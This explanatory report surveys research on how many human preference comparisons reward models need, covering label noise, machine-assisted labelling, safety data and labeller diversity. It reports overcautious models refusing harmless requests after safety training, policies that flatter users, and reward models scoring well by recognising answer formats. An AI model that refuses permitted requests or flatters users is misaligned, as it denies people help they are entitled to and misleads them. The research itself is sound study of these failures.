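| Training data | Size | Overall | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | About 10,000 pairs | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| Open Assistant | Over 160,000 messages | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 76.0% | 89.9% |
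| Anthropic's 2022 data | Over 160,000 comparisons | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer | Over 37,000 rated responses | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |

HelpSteer2's largest lead over the next-best dataset was on hard chat, where the reward model has to tell a good response from an excellent one. It gave no advantage on easy chat, where one response is plainly bad.

Careful labelling was only one of the differences between these datasets. Most of HelpSteer2's responses came from three generations of NVIDIA models and were about three times as long as those in HelpSteer, which all came from one older model. The responses in Anthropic's data also came from models that were weak by 2024 standards. A reward model trained only on weak responses has few examples of the difference between good and excellent ones. NVIDIA's two datasets share the same five scales, but comparing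 them still doesn't separate the effect of extra labellers from the effects of new prompts and better responses.

The test favoured HelpSteer2 in some ways too. The team chose the weights for the five ratings to maximise the RewardBench score. This probably had little effect, since using the helpfulness rating alone lowered the larger model's score by only one point. The overall figure also leaves out a fifth category, drawn from older preference datasets, on which the HelpSteer2 model scored 66.5% and the others between 66.7% and 68.8%. If that category counted equally, HelpSteer2 would still lead Open Assistant by 84.3% to 76.6%.

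The policies improved less than the reward models. Wang and colleagues turned the ratings into 7,221 comparisons and used DPO to train a policy on them. Its score on Arena Hard, a test of difficult requests, rose from 39.6 to 41.8, which is within the margin of error. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 60.3% to 63.2%, but its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 32.9% to 30.7%.

The team also reports that its policies matched or beat Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct with 1% as much data. At least one policy did so on each test, but none did so on all of them. The 1% includes 100,000 demonstrations, about 93% of them written by other models, but not the data used to build those models.

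### From ratings to comparisons

HelpSteer2's labellers had also compared the two responses to each prompt. They marked one as slightly better, better or much better, and could not declare a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released these judgements after averaging the three that agreed most closely for each pair. Before training, they dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three were far apart and the 22% whose average showed almost no preference for either response. That left 7,118 comparisons, 6,766 of them for training.

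An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these comparisons scored 91.5% on RewardBench. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference raised this to 92.7%. The team reached 94.1%, the best result as of 1 October 2024, by starting from a model already trained on the helpfulness ratings and then adjusting the finished reward model's parameters.

The 91.5% score is the most direct evidence that fewer than 7,000 comparisons can train a general reward model, at least for the requests that RewardBench covers. However, the model did not learn everything from those comparisons, because the team started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions and which scored 84.0% as a judge without this training.

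RewardBench has since become much less useful. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best reward models score above 95% on it, and that some of its items contain clues to the correct response. In the mathematics items, for example, correct and incorrect responses present their final answers in different formats, so a reward model can score well by recognising the format.

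NVIDIA's researchers, who had the strongest case for a small dataset, made their next one more than four times as large, mainly to cover kinds of request that HelpSteer2 had excluded. It had 40,476 judged pairs, compared with 9,125 in HelpSteer2 when near-ties are included, and added science, programming in 14 languages and conversations in 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people took part. Science judges needed a relevant degree, and code judges needed experience as software engineers. Reward models trained on this data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, two harder tests, about ten points above the best earlier results.

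### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments within a single dataset avoid some of these confounds. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of four public datasets. For most datasets, adding examples did not improve results on most parts of RewardBench, and sometimes made them worse. Training on 10,000 examples from the data behind Safe RLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's.

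Shen and colleagues don't specify which part of the test this refers to. The Safe RLHF data gave the best safety scores at every size, so the result probably reflects how well the data matched the task more than how carefully people labelled it. Each doubling of this dataset also raised scores on new examples from the same source by 2.4 to 4.7 points, a larger gain than for the other three datasets.

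The team then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs. By the rule derived above, this makes the dataset only as useful as one (1 − 2 × 0.3)², or 16%, of its size, whatever errors it already contained. After the swap, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, which contradicts Shen and colleagues' conclusion that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. If the best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it would mean 55%, which is close to guessing.

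Most of the losses were much smaller than that, as expected from a flat learning curve. Cutting a dataset to 16% of its size is the same as halving it about 2.6 times, so a reward model that gains one to five points from each doubling would lose roughly 3 to 13 points. Noise seems harmless in such experiments partly because the datasets were already large enough that extra labels added little. The same error rate could do far more damage in a set of 1,000 comparisons.

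Noisy labels also shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, an effect that accuracy doesn't measure. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the reward models' predictions moved towards 50%, even where they still ranked the right response first. With smaller gaps, the penalty for drifting from the starting model outweighs more of the reward when a developer trains a policy.

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) varied the quality and quantity of labels across more than 12,000 training runs. The labels came from an existing reward model instead of people, with more mistakes on pairs whose true scores were close. The main experiments varied the error rate from 5% to 38% with 40,000 labels, then varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 with the error setting fixed. They don't directly compare a small clean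 set with a large noisy one, but they show that the best method depends on label quality. Bradley–Terry reward models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, a simpler method that predicts whether each response won, without looking at its opponent, did better.

The choice of pairs also mattered. Comparing two responses to the same prompt often failed to produce a useful reward model when the responses were similar in quality. Comparing responses to different prompts worked much better, though the benefit shrank as responses to the same prompt varied more in quality. People would find comparisons across prompts harder, because they would have to judge unrelated responses against each other, such as a recipe and an answer about tax.

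Variety in what responses say does not make up for a lack of variety in their quality. Shen and colleagues found that selecting pairs whose two responses had less similar meanings made little difference to reward models with a billion parameters or more.

### Which labels to throw away

Removing unreliable labels makes a dataset smaller but more accurate, and the rule can estimate which effect is larger. Suppose that 700 comparisons are 90% accurate and another 300 are 60% accurate. If all 1,000 are weighted equally, they are worth 1,000 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2)², or about 384 error-free comparisons. The 700 more accurate ones alone are worth 448, so the developer does better by dropping the other 300.

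The 300 weak labels still contain some information. If the developer weights each comparison by 2a − 1, the good labels get a weight of 0.8 and the weak ones 0.2, and the whole set is worth 460. Without weighting, adding a small batch of weaker labels helps only if their 2a − 1 is more than half that of the rest. If the rest of the dataset is 85% accurate, the batch must be more than 67.5% accurate to help.

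Lin and colleagues found pairs in Anthropic's data that probably fall below such a cut-off. They trained a reward model on the full dataset, then sorted the pairs by the gap between its scores for the two responses. GPT-4 judged a sample of 512 pairs 12 times each. Its judgements matched the original labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

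The researchers then trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps, and used these models to train policies. GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Policy | All pairs | Best random sample | Best selection by score gap | Share of pairs selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
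| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

*Share of comparisons that the policy won.*

The gains are probably somewhat overstated because the team tried several cut-offs for each policy and reported the best one, although it did the same for the random samples. The selected reward models were no more accurate than the others on new comparisons, but they made more confident predictions, which may have given the policies a clearer signal.

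The selection didn't reduce the cost of labelling either. Lin and colleagues needed a reward model trained on the full dataset of about 120,000 comparisons to decide which pairs to keep, and they still kept tens of thousands. Their result is good evidence for cleaning a large dataset, but weaker evidence for collecting a small one.

In OpenAI's earlier work on Reddit summaries, by contrast, Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their comparisons generally hurt performance, and that keeping even the labels the labellers were unsure of worked better. Those labels may have been accurate enough to pass the cut-off, since OpenAI trained and monitored its labellers closely. The rule also ignores that close pairs help show which responses are nearly equal.

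### Leaving most of the labels to a machine

Another way to use a small number of human judgements is to have a language model label everything and ask people to correct its labels. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried this at Microsoft in *RLTHF*, using Anthropic's 161,000 training comparisons and OpenAI's 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries.

GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and a reward model is trained on its labels. The researchers then look for pairs where the reward model disagrees with GPT-4o's label, since these labels are likely to be mistakes. They automatically reverse the labels with the most extreme disagreement and give the next most doubtful pairs to people to label. The reward model is then trained again on the human labels and the machine labels it is most confident about. After several rounds, it labels the whole dataset for DPO.

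With human labels for 6% of Anthropic's data, or nearly 10,000 pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% of the summary data, or about 6,500 pairs, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Xu and colleagues then trained policies and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the policies' responses with those of a model trained only on demonstrations.

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
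|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The choice of pairs for people to label clearly mattered, and so did the way the researchers used those labels. A few thousand good labels can have almost no effect when mixed with far more poor ones. In a separate test on Anthropic's data that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of human corrections raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.8% when the team added them to the machine labels. When the team repeated each human label four times and left out the most doubtful machine labels, accuracy reached 87.7%.

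However, the "human" labels in this experiment were previously published labels altered using a reward model. Xu and colleagues trained the model on all the published labels, then reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, which was 25% of Anthropic's data and 20% of the summary data. They treated the resulting labels as correct throughout the study. Some of the reversals must have fixed real mistakes, because policies trained on the changed labels did better. But the changes also brought the labels into line with a reward model, which made them easier for another reward model to predict from a small sample. Real labellers would be less consistent, so matching them fully might take more than 6% or 7%.

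Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model. They trained a language model with as few as 125 million parameters on a share of the human comparisons, had it label the remaining pairs, and used those labels to train a larger policy. Each pair's DPO loss gets a weight of

C = 2(σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.5),

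where A is the response to which the small model gives the higher score. The weight is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 when they differ by one point and 0.91 when they differ by three. If σ(r_A − r_B) is a good estimate of the chance that the label is right, C is exactly 2a − 1, the weight that makes the most of labels of mixed accuracy.

Afzali and colleagues report that a policy trained this way with 20% of the human annotations outperformed one trained with standard DPO on all of them. The small model's labels may be better than the human labels they replace, because each draws on what the model learned from thousands of people's choices, which averages out some individual mistakes.

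It is not entirely clear what the paper means by 100%. The abstract refers to all the annotations, but according to the description of the experiments, the human baseline was trained only on the pairs that the small model would otherwise label. Another reward model, rather than people, judged the results, and the team ran each experiment once. Twenty per cent of Anthropic's data is about 34,000 comparisons, far more than a few thousand.

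In both projects, the policy trained on a large dataset whose labels came mostly from machines. The results support collecting fewer human judgements when a capable model can label the easy cases. They don't show that the policy could have learned as much from the human comparisons alone.

### Writing instructions from 20 pairs

A developer can also use comparisons without training the model on them. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) give a language model 10 to 50 pairs of responses and ask it to propose rules that explain why one response in each pair is better. Their software merges similar rules, tests them on other pairs and ranks them. A second model then turns the remaining rules into a specification, a set of instructions that the policy receives with each user's request.

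The researchers compared this with DPO on about 1,000 pairs. They report in the text that the specification won 66.4% of comparisons when based on 10 pairs and 69.8% when based on 20, but their table gives averages of 63.9% and 65.0%. The higher figures match the average of five of the seven datasets, leaving out the mathematics problems and Anthropic's helpfulness data. On the helpfulness data, the specification based on 20 pairs won only 29% of the time.

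| Dataset | 10 pairs | 20 pairs | 30 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 63% | 67% | 72% | 69% |
| Secure code | 69% | 65% | 70% | 70% |
| Therapy responses | 43% | 60% | 47% | 66% |
| Technical questions | 66% | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| Common misconceptions | 91% | 93% | 27% | 61% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 40% | 29% | 52% | 30% |
| Mathematics | 75% | 77% | 71% | 74% |
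| Average of all seven | 63.9% | 65.0% | 58.1% | 62.3% |

*Share of comparisons in which the specification beat DPO.*

The specifications won consistently on code, technical questions and mathematics, and adding pairs made little difference there. The results on common misconceptions are too erratic to show whether the number of pairs mattered. Curating the pairs didn't help. With the default way of writing specifications, 20 random pairs did better on average than 20 chosen for high quality, low quality, or a large or small difference between the responses.

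Language models judged all these comparisons, and the choice of judge could reverse the result. Google's Gemma gave the specification for Anthropic's data its 29%, but GLM-5.1, the judge in the main evaluation, gave a specification from the same set-up 58%. Krishnan and colleagues describe GLM-5.1 as clearly better than chance at recovering known preferences, but on one of the three datasets where they checked this, it was right on 12 of 20 pairs, a result guessing would often produce.

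The method should work best when a few rules can express what people want and the model can already follow them. Twenty pairs can be enough to get a model to avoid a specific security flaw if it learned about that flaw in pretraining. Krishnan and colleagues expect the method to fail when a single label covers many unrelated tasks, and give Anthropic's helpfulness data as the example. Their results are therefore evidence about narrow behaviours. The method doesn't train a reward model, so the results don't show that 20 comparisons could train a general one.

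### LIMA's 1,000 examples

People often cite *LIMA*, a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, as evidence for small datasets. *LIMA* describes training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, after which it responded well to a wide range of requests. But those examples were demonstrations, and the training used no comparisons or reward model.

A demonstration gives the model a target for every token, so a 300-token answer provides 300 corrections. The label on a comparison provides at most one bit of information, and about 0.4 bits if labels are right 85% of the time. A set of 1,000 demonstrations therefore provides a quite different amount of training signal from a set of 1,000 comparisons.

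Demonstrations and rankings also teach different things. A model can learn the form of a helpful answer by imitating good ones, especially if it already gained the knowledge it needs in pretraining. A reward model has to score whatever the policy writes, including fluent mistakes, needless refusals and flattery. LIMA's training set contained no rejected answers, so it gave no direct information about which of two flawed responses is worse.

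## What does a small set of comparisons miss?

Careful labelling makes the comparisons in a dataset more accurate, but a reward model can also fail on requests, responses and preferences that the dataset doesn't contain. Small datasets have more of these gaps, and labelling the same pairs again won't fill them.

### Rare requests

Suppose one type of dangerous request makes up 0.5% of the prompts a model receives. A developer who draws 300 prompts at random will get 1.5 of these requests on average, and the chance of getting none is 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. A thousand prompts will contain five on average. A service that answers a million prompts a day will receive about 5,000 such requests in that time.

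Users also make many kinds of rare request. If 20 types each made up 0.5% of prompts, a random sample of 300 would miss four or five types. A random sample of 1,000 would probably include all 20, but with only about five examples of each. If labellers are right 85% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of a type's five labels is wrong.

Developers can choose prompts by type instead of at random. Collecting 50 examples of the dangerous request by random sampling would take about 10,000 prompts, but a developer who searches for them directly needs only 50 judgements. An automatic classifier can help with the search. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a moderation model to help assemble 6,700 conversations for safety training. They deliberately included requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, such as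 a request to classify hateful text.

Targeting works only for dangers that the developer has thought of. Red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, can uncover others. Anthropic's crowdworkers did this for its harmlessness data. Red teaming is still limited by what those people think to try, and it produces far more attacks than a model would meet in ordinary use, so a dataset needs harmless requests as well.

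### How few safety examples can change behaviour

The clearest evidence that a few hundred examples can make a model safer comes from demonstrations rather than comparisons. For *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues took 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The replies in such datasets were often too generic to be good refusals, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write safe replies and checked them by hand. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these demonstrations to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained three small open models on the combined data.

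Harmfulness started to fall with only 100 safety demonstrations and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, while the models did about as well as before on general tests. But the models had a lot of room to improve. Without the demonstrations, one gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers read through.

The wording of the examples also mattered. Bianchi and colleagues had rewritten questions such as "How do I break into a house?" as instructions to write a guide. Models trained on the original questions complied with unsafe instructions more often than models trained on the rewritten versions. A dataset can therefore cover a subject but miss a common way of asking about it.

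Bianchi and colleagues tested direct requests and expected skilled attackers to get around the training. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024), which also fine-tunes models on examples rather than comparisons, reports a high level of safety with only 100 toxic prompts. But attacks on one of its models succeeded 63% of the time after training with 100 unsafe examples, and 20% of the time with 1,000. How many examples seem enough depends on how hard people try to break the model.

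There is less evidence for comparisons. Mu and colleagues cut their human safety data, which included both comparisons and demonstrations, to 518 responses spread evenly over the types of content and behaviour. This came to about 130 prompts with four responses each. The resulting policy was slightly worse than one trained on all the human safety data, both at avoiding unsafe content and at answering harmless requests. The team suspects that so few comparisons couldn't teach the reward model which requests should be refused.

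*DOG-DPO* (2026) selected 11.6% of a collection of safety comparisons so that they covered a wide range of the differences between responses. Policies trained on this selection were competitive with those trained on the whole collection. This is good evidence that many safety comparisons repeat one another, but somebody had to collect and label the whole collection before the method could choose from it.

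### Needless refusals

When Bianchi and colleagues trained a model with 2,000 safety demonstrations, it responded with exaggerated caution to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that sounded dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" They suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. If so, adding more refusals made that gap in coverage worse.

The first policy that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety data had a similar problem. It refused every harmless request in the evaluation, and so got a perfect score for safety. The prompts included harmless requests, but the comparisons contained too few low-ranked refusals of them, so the reward model didn't learn that a refusal could be a bad response. The dataset needed more bad refusals for labellers to reject, so better labels on the existing responses wouldn't have helped.

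After the team corrected the data, the policy still refused many more harmless requests than one trained only for helpfulness. The human safety data made up about 1% of the comparisons and 3% of the demonstrations. Members of the team judged the final models:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
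| With human safety data added | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% |

For the rule-based rewards, a language model checks whether short statements about each response are true, such as that it refuses the request or judges the user. The researchers add a weighted sum of the answers to the reward model's score. They labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the instructions for these checks, and had language models generate the rest of the safety data. This worked because they could write down exactly which requests to refuse and how. The method helps less where people recognise a good response but can't state the rule.

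Comparisons made by AI systems can cause needless refusals as well. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used DPO on such comparisons to make an already safe model safer. The model's accuracy on a test of needless refusals fell from 91.84% to 80.67%. With a more standard way of choosing the pairs, the model scored 100% on the safety test, but its accuracy on the refusal test fell as low as 51.82%.

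*Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* disputes that refusals in the training data cause overcaution, because its own method and Bianchi and colleagues' method both made models overcautious. The source of the refusals may matter more. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of preferred response to unsafe requests. The model assigned very low probability to refusals written by people, and training towards them made it refuse too often and lose some of its earlier abilities. The developers didn't see these side effects when they used refusals that the model had been prompted to write itself. The report gives no figures for the difference, but it is one reason to collect comparisons between responses that resemble the model's own.

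### When the model changes

A policy's faults change as it improves, so comparisons of its old responses contain fewer and fewer examples of what it now gets wrong. Suppose an early model flatters the user in 1% of its responses and a later version does so in 20%. A pair teaches the reward model about flattery only if one response flatters and the other doesn't. About 20 of every 1,000 pairs from the early model would meet this condition (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000), compared with 320 of every 1,000 from the later one. Labelling the early pairs more carefully wouldn't increase that number.

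The old comparisons are still somewhat useful because they discourage the policy from returning to faults it no longer has. But they provide little guidance on new faults, which is how over-optimisation can begin.

Labelling guidelines also change, and when they do, some correct labels become wrong and the developer has to find and replace them. Mu and colleagues trained one policy with safety data that followed outdated guidelines, and it refused too many harmless requests, though the labellers may have followed those guidelines perfectly.

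Developers therefore collect comparisons in batches, each using responses from the latest policy. Lambert says that a team hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week of a six-week contract. If a team can't fit the data into its training process quickly, the data goes stale. An inexperienced team may reach the last weeks still collecting comparisons of responses from a model it has little confidence in. It can't always pause, because suppliers book specialists in subjects such as mathematics and programming weeks ahead.

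Collecting comparisons in batches is hard when the total is small. A thousand comparisons spread over five rounds leaves 200 per round. If the developer draws the prompts at random, each round has a 37% chance of missing a type of request that makes up 0.5% of prompts.

Comparisons from users could keep the data up to date cheaply. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two responses and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users know their own requests better than a hired labeller does, but have no incentive to choose carefully. Developers also can't check them by repeating questions. Cai and Li suggest taking the two responses from different models, one of them known to be stronger. In their formula, a user chooses the stronger model's response with probability

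1/2 + η(μ − 1/2),

where μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model should win, and η runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone fully attentive. If μ is 0.7, an attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time and a random clicker 50%. With enough choices from each user, a developer can estimate η and drop the careless ones.

### Does a good benchmark score mean better training?

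A reward model may be accurate on a fixed test and still be a poor guide for a particular policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. In one test, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 responses from the same language model to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Reward models with higher benchmark scores tended to choose better responses, with a correlation of 0.87.

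The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less precisely. The team used 17 of the reward models to train the same starting policy with PPO. Very low benchmark scores went with worse policies, but above a moderate level, a higher score made little difference. Among reward models suited to the starting policy, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced about equally good policies.

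Matching the reward model to the policy mattered more. Results fell significantly when the two had started from different models, even if the reward model had one of the top benchmark scores. They also fell when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts than PPO used. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model with a successful model's recipe, instead of using the finished model.

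Lambert, one of the researchers behind *RewardBench 2*, cites it in his textbook as evidence that on-policy comparisons are important for RLHF. The paper supports that view only indirectly, because its experiments varied the reward models' starting model and training data and did not compare old responses with new ones from the same policy. They also used only one starting policy, and only reward models that divide text into tokens in the same way.

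These results affect how much weight to give HelpSteer2's high score on the original RewardBench, which is the main evidence that fewer than 7,000 comparisons can train a general reward model. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher scores on that benchmark went with worse results after RLHF. A developer with a small dataset should therefore use prompts from the intended use to test both the reward model and the policy trained with it.

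### Whose preferences are in the data?

Only 19 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors answered OpenAI's voluntary survey about their backgrounds. Most of the 19 were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI had chosen its contractors partly for how well they agreed with its researchers, so they were unlikely to represent the people who later used its models.

A few labellers can produce very consistent data that reflects only a narrow group. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users would like its reply to a bereaved person to mention faith, but the developer hires labellers from a group in which only 10% would. Two of these labellers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while two randomly chosen users would agree only 52% of the time. The higher agreement rate makes the narrow group's labels look far better, but a reward model trained on them will give a higher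 score to the reply that doesn't mention faith, which most users like less.

Mu and colleagues report that some labellers who ranked replies to people in danger of self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Filtering labellers for quality can make the problem worse. Cai and Li's method, in its simplest form, assumes that the stronger model should win equally often with every user, so a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, and the developer might discard their choices.

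Choosing labellers at random from the users would remove this slant, but a small group could still be unrepresentative by chance. In the example, there is a 17% chance that most of ten randomly chosen users would hold the minority view, and a 7% chance with 40. Asking the same people to judge thousands more pairs wouldn't reduce that risk. The number of labellers therefore matters separately from the number of comparisons, and public datasets vary widely in both.

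| Dataset | Comparisons | Labellers | Average per labeller | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | 0% |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 66% |

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations that people from 75 countries held with 21 language models, along with the scores they gave the responses. Participants' rankings of the models depended on where they lived. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. The sample was far more varied than most, but it contained only English speakers and leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

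The team then simulated what happens when a few people choose a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations, and picked the model that each group rated highest. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the whole population liked less. Groups made up only of men tended to pick models that left everyone else less satisfied. Groups of 100 white Americans picked models that did slightly better on average for the US population than those picked by mixed groups of 100, but non-white participants were worse off.

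This experiment tested how people choose between finished models, so it doesn't measure how many labellers a reward model needs. It does suggest a limit to what better sampling can achieve. The most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice in only 45% of the opening rounds where they saw it, even though they had at most three others to choose from. No single model would have satisfied most participants, however many the developer had asked.

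### Preferences the responses leave out

Even a representative group of labellers can't express a preference for a kind of response they aren't shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose between responses that reflected different values, such as a religious or a secular reply to someone struggling with a loss. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when the researchers gave 21 language models the same prompts in English, the answers leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

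Developers usually draw several responses independently from one or more models. When Zhang and colleagues drew four this way, the set included a response with traditional values 15% of the time on average. When they instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

To measure the effect on training, the team took PRISM's prompts and had a GPT-4o judge choose whichever response better fitted a particular value. Models trained on independently drawn responses hardly moved towards that value, even when the responses came from 21 different models. When trained on the deliberately varied responses with DPO and similar methods, they beat the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so people might not notice as large a change. But since both datasets used the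 same judge and prompts, the difference between them must come from the responses.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinions differ on a question instead of treating one person's choice as the answer.

*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) used a smaller sample to compare people's preferences with the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four responses to every prompt. Three of the four responses were written to reflect different opinions. A model told to apply the Spec also ranked the responses, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.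 OpenAI changed parts of the Spec as a result and set other proposals aside.

A thousand people can thus show where a written standard differs from public opinion, even if they don't supply enough data to train a general reward model. The 80% figure probably doesn't measure support for the Spec alone because, as OpenAI acknowledges, the model that applied the Spec had already learned from data about human preferences. Participants also had to read English, and they judged each prompt without weighing wider risks such as mass political manipulation.

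### How far better sampling can go

A developer can often gain more by choosing better prompts, responses and labellers than by adding more comparisons of the same kind. The number of comparisons needed depends on how varied the intended use is. Suppose a company's support assistant handles ten kinds of request in one language, and 30 comparisons are enough for each kind. The developer needs 300 comparisons. A general assistant that handles 200 kinds of request in ten languages has 2,000 combinations of request and language, and would need 60,000 comparisons at the same rate.

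The real number for a general assistant is probably lower, because reward models apply some of what they learn from one kind of request to another. OpenAI's early reward model for Reddit summaries also worked on news articles. But Bianchi and colleagues' models didn't transfer all of their caution from questions to instructions on the same subjects, so a developer has to test for this transfer. Malik and colleagues found that reward models trained on two public collections together did better on average than those trained on either alone, whichever language model they started from. One collection helped more with safety and the other with factual accuracy. The combined data was also larger, so the gain may not have come from variety alone.
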